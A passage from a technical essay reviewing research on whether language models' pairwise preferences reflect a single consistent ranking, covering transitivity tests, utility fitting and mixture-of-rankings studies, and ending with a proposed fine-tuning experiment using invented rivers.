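The third score depends on how strong the model's preferences are, so it makes the model trained on the utility target look much more sensitive to irrelevant options than the untrained model. The untrained model barely preferred any portfolio to another, so even a large disturbance hardly changed its odds. The last column corrects for this by converting the typical disturbance into the change in expected return that would shift the odds equally. The conversion is rough because it treats the average score as one typical comparison. By this measure, the utility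 target alone reduced the sensitivity by at least half, and the penalties reduced it further. At $\beta = 0.0001$, the model with penalties also had more training data, which may explain some of the further reduction.

Almost all triples were already transitive. With the penalties and $\beta = 0.0045$, the number of transitive triples fell to 115 of 120, although one of the penalties was for cycles.

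The test pairs were new, but their returns and risks lay within the range used in training, and the question had the same wording. Buchanan and Foster tried other wordings only on untrained models. The fine-tuned models learned the utility function for this question, but they might not apply it when dividing money among several funds or choosing an insurance policy.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, used consistent choices to train Amazon's time-series model Chronos-2 to predict what people buy. They generated 50,000 artificial consumers whose purchases satisfied the axiom in Afriat's theorem. Training on these purchases reduced the error in predicting real consumers' next choice by 31%, even though only 20 of the 154 real consumers satisfied the axiom.

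## Whether one ranking lies behind a model's answers

Aguiar and Kashaev judged their model by how well it predicted purchases they had not used to fit it. A similar approach can test whether a language model's judgments come from one ranking. A researcher chooses the item scores that best fit some of the judgments, then uses those scores to predict the rest. If one ranking produces the answers, the predictions should hold for pairs the researcher left out and for new wordings and tasks.

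### Predicting one judgment from others

In the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu and colleagues tried for repairing labels, each item has a score $\theta$, and the odds of preferring A to B are $e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}$. The odds of preferring A to C are therefore the odds of preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of preferring B to C. If a language model prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, both odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the odds of preferring A to C should be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of about 0.69.

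Checking for cycles is a much weaker test than fitting scores, because the model only has to prefer A to C at least half the time. Rates of 0.51 and 0.99 would both pass, though neither fits the scores. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs but have only 49 independent score differences, so the scores cannot fit every possible set of answers.

A wrong prediction from Bradley-Terry doesn't rule out a single ranking, because Bradley-Terry also makes strong assumptions about noise and context. For example, *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* explains that it assumes the preference for a clementine over a grapefruit doesn't depend on whether the other items are citrus fruits or include cheesecake. A weaker hypothesis keeps one score per item but allows any noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every item. If A is chosen over B and B over C, each with probability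 at least one half, then the probability of choosing A over C must be at least as high as the larger of those two probabilities. Psychologists call this strong stochastic transitivity.

| Hypothesis | A over C, if A over B and B over C are both 0.6 |
|---|---|
| No cycle in the majority answers | at least 0.5 |
| One score per item, equal noise | at least 0.6 |
| Bradley-Terry | about 0.69 |
| A mixture of rankings | at least 0.2 |

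### Switching between rankings

The last row describes a model that has several rankings and draws one at random for each answer. Each ranking is transitive, but the pooled answers can contain a cycle, just as the pooled votes of several consistent annotators can. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied this idea to people, whose choices can vary between occasions even if each choice follows some ranking.

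For any three items, a mixture of rankings has to satisfy

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1.$$

The left side is at most 1 in any single ranking, because if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C and the third term subtracts 1. An average over rankings therefore can't exceed 1 either. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) notes that for up to five items, probabilities that obey this rule on every triple always fit some mixture of rankings.

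With six items the guarantee fails. Suppose a model always prefers Y and Z to A, X and Z to B, and X and Y to C, and flips a coin for every other pair. Every triple obeys the rule, yet no mixture of rankings produces these answers. If a ranking in the mixture put A above X and B above Y, its order would have to be B, Y, A, X, because the model always prefers Y to A. But the model never prefers B to X. By the same reasoning, each ranking can contain at most one of "A over X", "B over Y" and "C over Z", so their probabilities can sum to at most 1, but in this example they sum to 1.5.

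A consistency loss computed on triples would not penalize these answers. If the answers were definite, ruling out cycles of three would be enough to guarantee a ranking. The missing inequalities cannot simply be added. In *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) knew of no complete list for more than seven items, and the list for eight items has at least 488,602,996 entries.

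Song and colleagues avoided the problem by using sets of five gambles. They tested 20 open models on five such sets, each written in six formats, for a total of 30 cases per model, and averaged the choice probabilities over both listing orders. On average, the models passed the mixture test in 25.2 cases at a low temperature, which makes next-word sampling less random, and in 28.1 at a high one. Song and colleagues do not take the rise as an improvement, because a high temperature pushes every choice towards a coin flip, and a model that chose by coin flip would pass the test.

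They also showed 12 of the models their own ten most recent choices before each question. The average number of passes fell from 26.4 to 16.7 on the mixture test, and from 22.7 to 11.1 on the test for majority cycles. If a model's answers came from a fixed ranking, a list of its earlier choices should not have made them less consistent. But the gambles came from experiments designed to provoke cycles in people, so the results probably overstate how often cycles occur elsewhere.

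### One utility function for 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence for a single ranking comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They put each question in both orders, usually sampled ten answers per prompt, and fitted a utility to every outcome. Their model treats the utility of outcome $x$ as a bell curve with its own mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that

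$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options and put the questions after long software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. In larger models, a lottery's utility was closer to the average utility of its prizes. When models could answer freely, for instance about which painting to save from a fire, the largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

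None of these models was trained specifically to be transitive. Any consistency method for large models therefore starts from a high baseline, so a low rate of cycles afterwards is weak evidence that the method worked.

Critics object that forcing models to choose creates preferences they would not otherwise express. Mazeika and colleagues had inferred that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gave GPT-4o a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and the model valued lives equally regardless of nationality. Without the midpoint, it again ranked lives by country. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their stated preferences, and they did so for 48.2% to 100% of the questions.

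Mazeika and colleagues allow for indifference. When a model answers "A" in both orders of the options, they count the answer as 50-50, which improves the fit. A ranking can contain ties, so neutral answers are not incoherent in themselves. Still, GPT-4o's two sets of answers about lives come from the same ranking only if the forced choices magnify differences too slight for it to report when it has a neutral option. That is possible, but a good fit to forced choices cannot show it.

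### Evidence for several rankings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute that one ranking is enough to predict a model's preferences. They asked seven open models to compare every pair within four sets of 50 items: which joke is funnier, which US city is larger, which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life, and which person to sacrifice in the Moral Machine dilemmas, where a runaway car must hit one of two groups. They used four prompts and both orders for each pair.

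They measured how far the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then simulated how large the shortfall would be if the model had one ranking and only sampling noise caused the shortfall. The actual shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases, including when they analyzed each combination of prompt and order separately. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

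The test is less general than Chawla and colleagues claim. They write that it covers every model with one score per item plus noise, including the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted. But the test assumes equal noise for all items, and Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance. Suppose three outcomes have means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0 and 10. The probability that the first beats the second is almost 1.00, and the probability that the second beats the third is 0.52, but the probability that the first beats the third is only 0.54. The model therefore severely violates strong stochastic transitivity even though it has a single ranking of means.

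However, unequal noise can't produce majority cycles in the model of Mazeika and colleagues, where one outcome beats another more than half the time exactly when its mean is higher. The sacrifice example is therefore evidence against a single ranking, unless it is a sampling accident. The average shortfall is weaker evidence because it combines majority cycles with milder violations.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings and treated some answers as coin flips. They held out whole pairs, and in most cases the mixture predicted these at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and the half-lives. They did not compare the mixture with a single ranking with unequal noise, a comparison that would settle the disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues.

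The mixture also leaves much of the intransitivity unexplained. These are the results for half-lives, where the last column gives the median shortfall beyond what sampling noise would produce:

| Model | Effective number of rankings | Excess shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 0.041 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.0 | 0.077 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.0 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.1 | 0.021 |
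| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.5 | 0.055 |

If switching between rankings caused the violations, models with one ranking should have had the smallest excess, but one of them, OLMo 3 7B, had the largest. Its answers seem to follow neither a single ranking with equal noise nor several rankings that the method could find.

The city comparisons are the easiest to interpret, since there is only one correct order. Gemma 4 31B used a single ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B used about three. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the ranking it used most. A model like this doesn't have one belief about Denver's size that a consistency loss could bring out.

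### When a better option loses

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that a researcher can fit a utility function to almost any set of choices, so the real test is whether preferences extend sensibly to altered options. They took outcomes from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. The versions might range from a poor generator to an excellent one, for example. Models then chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. If a model prefers an ordinary generator to a kayak and a better generator to the ordinary one, it should not prefer the kayak to the better generator.

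The experiment used 100 ladders and 16 model configurations, with 20 trials for each comparison. For each ladder and statement, a model passed if its preference for the ladder's outcome never fell as the outcome improved. Models passed 59.5% of the time on average, with scores ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. They often failed even though they could usually tell which version of an outcome was better. When Ajayi and colleagues asked for direct comparisons between versions on the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

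Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Letting the models reason first raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The pass rate can be too lenient or too strict. Seven equal win rates count as a pass, so a model that always prefers some statement to the generator passes without responding to the generator's quality. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its choices showed a significant trend in only 58.0% of cases, so at least 22% of its cases passed without one. The lowest pass rate, 10.1%, belongs to a base model whose preferences the researchers read from exact probabilities instead of counting trials. Even a tiny dip anywhere on the ladder made it fail a case, although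 its preferences followed the ladder closely overall.

Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of the combinations, with one slope per ladder and one score per comparison statement. On the remaining 20%, it gave a higher probability to a choice the language model made than to one it did not make 91.8% of the time. This figure fell to 66.4% when they shuffled the versions. Their data support a rough common scale with many local reversals.

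That is easier to reconcile with Mazeika and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Most triples drawn at random from 500 outcomes contain items that are far apart, and even a noisy judge rarely ranks such items in a cycle. A ladder deliberately includes items that are close together. Ajayi and colleagues reply that a fixed set of outcomes tests only whether existing preferences fit together, not whether they extend to stronger versions of the same reasons. They concede that some adjacent versions may still be too similar for models to distinguish.

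### Prices and written work

Changing the form of the answer is a harder test than changing the options. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asks models about flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms for a person whose wishes the prompt describes. It then checks whether one utility function in dollars can reproduce the average answers to several types of question. For example, if a model values one flight at $400 and another at $340, it should be indifferent between them once the first costs $60 more. No single function fit the average answers. If the person's utility can be expressed in dollars, the answers to at least one type of question must therefore misstate it.

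Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. For seven models, fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices between outcomes. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated texts, after being told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When the models were told directly to make an effort, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect improvements.

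This is stronger evidence about motivation than about consistency. A model could have a perfectly stable ranking of outcomes and still write equally well for all of them, as a translator might. Advice tests the ranking more directly, and Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' advice on donations followed their measured preferences.

### Adding up preferences in the weights

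A ranking might also be visible in how fine-tuning changes the weights. Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on dilemmas between two values, using 3,200 dilemmas for each pair of values. One version learned to put honesty before justice and another to put justice before autonomy. The models chose the intended option at least 98% of the time on similar test dilemmas and over 90% on dilemmas written by people.

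Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives a task vector, a list of the changes. Agarwal and Choudhury first removed the part of the vector that made the model answer in the right format. When they subtracted the rest from the original model's weights, the preference reversed, usually with at least 80% of the accuracy of training the reversed preference directly.

Agarwal and Choudhury then combined the vectors for "honesty over justice" and "justice over autonomy", hoping the model would put honesty before autonomy. The results were still close to random after they searched extensively for the best proportions. The angles between the preference vectors were above 80°, and they describe the vectors as orthogonal.

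If the three values corresponded to perpendicular vectors $h$, $j$ and $a$ of equal length in the weights, the two trainings would produce the vectors $h-j$ and $j-a$. The angle between these would be 120°, and their sum would be $h-a$, the missing preference. An angle near 90° instead suggests that the two trainings had little in common, because unrelated vectors in a space with so many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

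The failure is evidence against this linear picture of values, at least in two small models. It is only weak evidence about whether a model can hold a ranking, because no single model learned both preferences. The first version was trained on a pair of values that didn't include autonomy, and the second on a pair that didn't include honesty. A ranking could also depend on the weights in ways that addition doesn't capture. A more direct experiment would be to train one model on both pairs and then ask it to choose between honesty and autonomy.

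The third preference in the dataset puts autonomy before honesty, so the three preferences form a cycle. Models learned this third preference as accurately as the other two. They can evidently learn a preference between two values without a ranking of all three.

### An experiment to settle the question

A fine-tuning experiment by Mazeika and colleagues comes close to what is needed. They simulated an assembly of US citizens with a language model and trained Llama-3.1-8B on its votes, using 10,196 questions about pairs from 373 outcomes. On 2,550 other pairs, the trained model agreed with the assembly's majority 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2% before training. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the model could have learned a score for each outcome and used the scores to answer the new pairs. But in open-ended questions, it named its own highest-utility option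 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. The training had no consistency term, and the experiment had no control to show what other training on the same questions would have done.

A more decisive experiment could use 40 invented rivers with randomly assigned lengths, so that neither prior knowledge nor alphabetical order would help. The researchers would label 200 of the 780 possible pairs, including all 39 pairs of rivers that are adjacent when ranked by length, which together imply the answers to the other 580. They would train on another 200 pairs without labels and keep the last 380 out of training.

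Three models would then receive the same questions for the same number of training steps:

- One trains on the labels and on a consistency loss that penalises cycles and changes of answer after a swap, applied to the unlabelled pairs.
- The control trains on the labels and, for the unlabelled pairs, on its own answers, without any selection for consistency.
- Another trains on the labels and on answers to the unlabelled pairs that the researchers derive from the ranking, much as REPAIR does.

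The last model would show whether a consistency loss achieves anything derived labels do not. Each version would need perhaps ten runs, because runs with identical settings differed widely in Dragonevskiy's trader experiments. Those experiments included a control and a held-out rule but no new kind of task.

After training, the researchers would fit one score per river to each model's answers in the trained wording only, then freeze the scores. They would use them to predict the model's answers on the 380 unseen pairs and to "Is X longer than Y?". The question "Which river is shorter?" would test a rule held out of training. The scores also predict choices among more than two rivers, with the probability of choosing each river proportional to $e^{\theta}$, where $\theta$ is its score. If four rivers have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the model should name the first as the longest about 61% of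 the time. In a task with several steps, the model could trade one river for another, for a small fee each time, to try to end up with the longest. A model whose trades follow the ranking would never pay to return to a river it had given up.

The frozen scores may predict answers in a new format badly only because the model is bad at sorting or trading. To check this, the researchers could fit a second set of scores to half of the answers in each new format and predict the other half. If the second set is right 90% of the time and the frozen scores 88%, the two formats share a ranking. If the frozen scores are right only 60% of the time, the model has a different ranking for each format. If both sets do badly, the new format has no stable ranking to compare.

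Repeating the experiment with jokes or moral choices would test preferences that have no correct order. For these, the researchers should also fit unequal noise and mixtures of rankings, to find out whether training merges several rankings into one or only hides the others when a question uses the trained wording. The most important test is whether the consistency-trained model is more predictable than its control outside that wording. If it is more predictable only in the trained wording, it has learned a pattern. If it is also more predictable on the reversed question, the choices among four rivers and the trades, the consistency loss has brought those answers closer to a single ranking.
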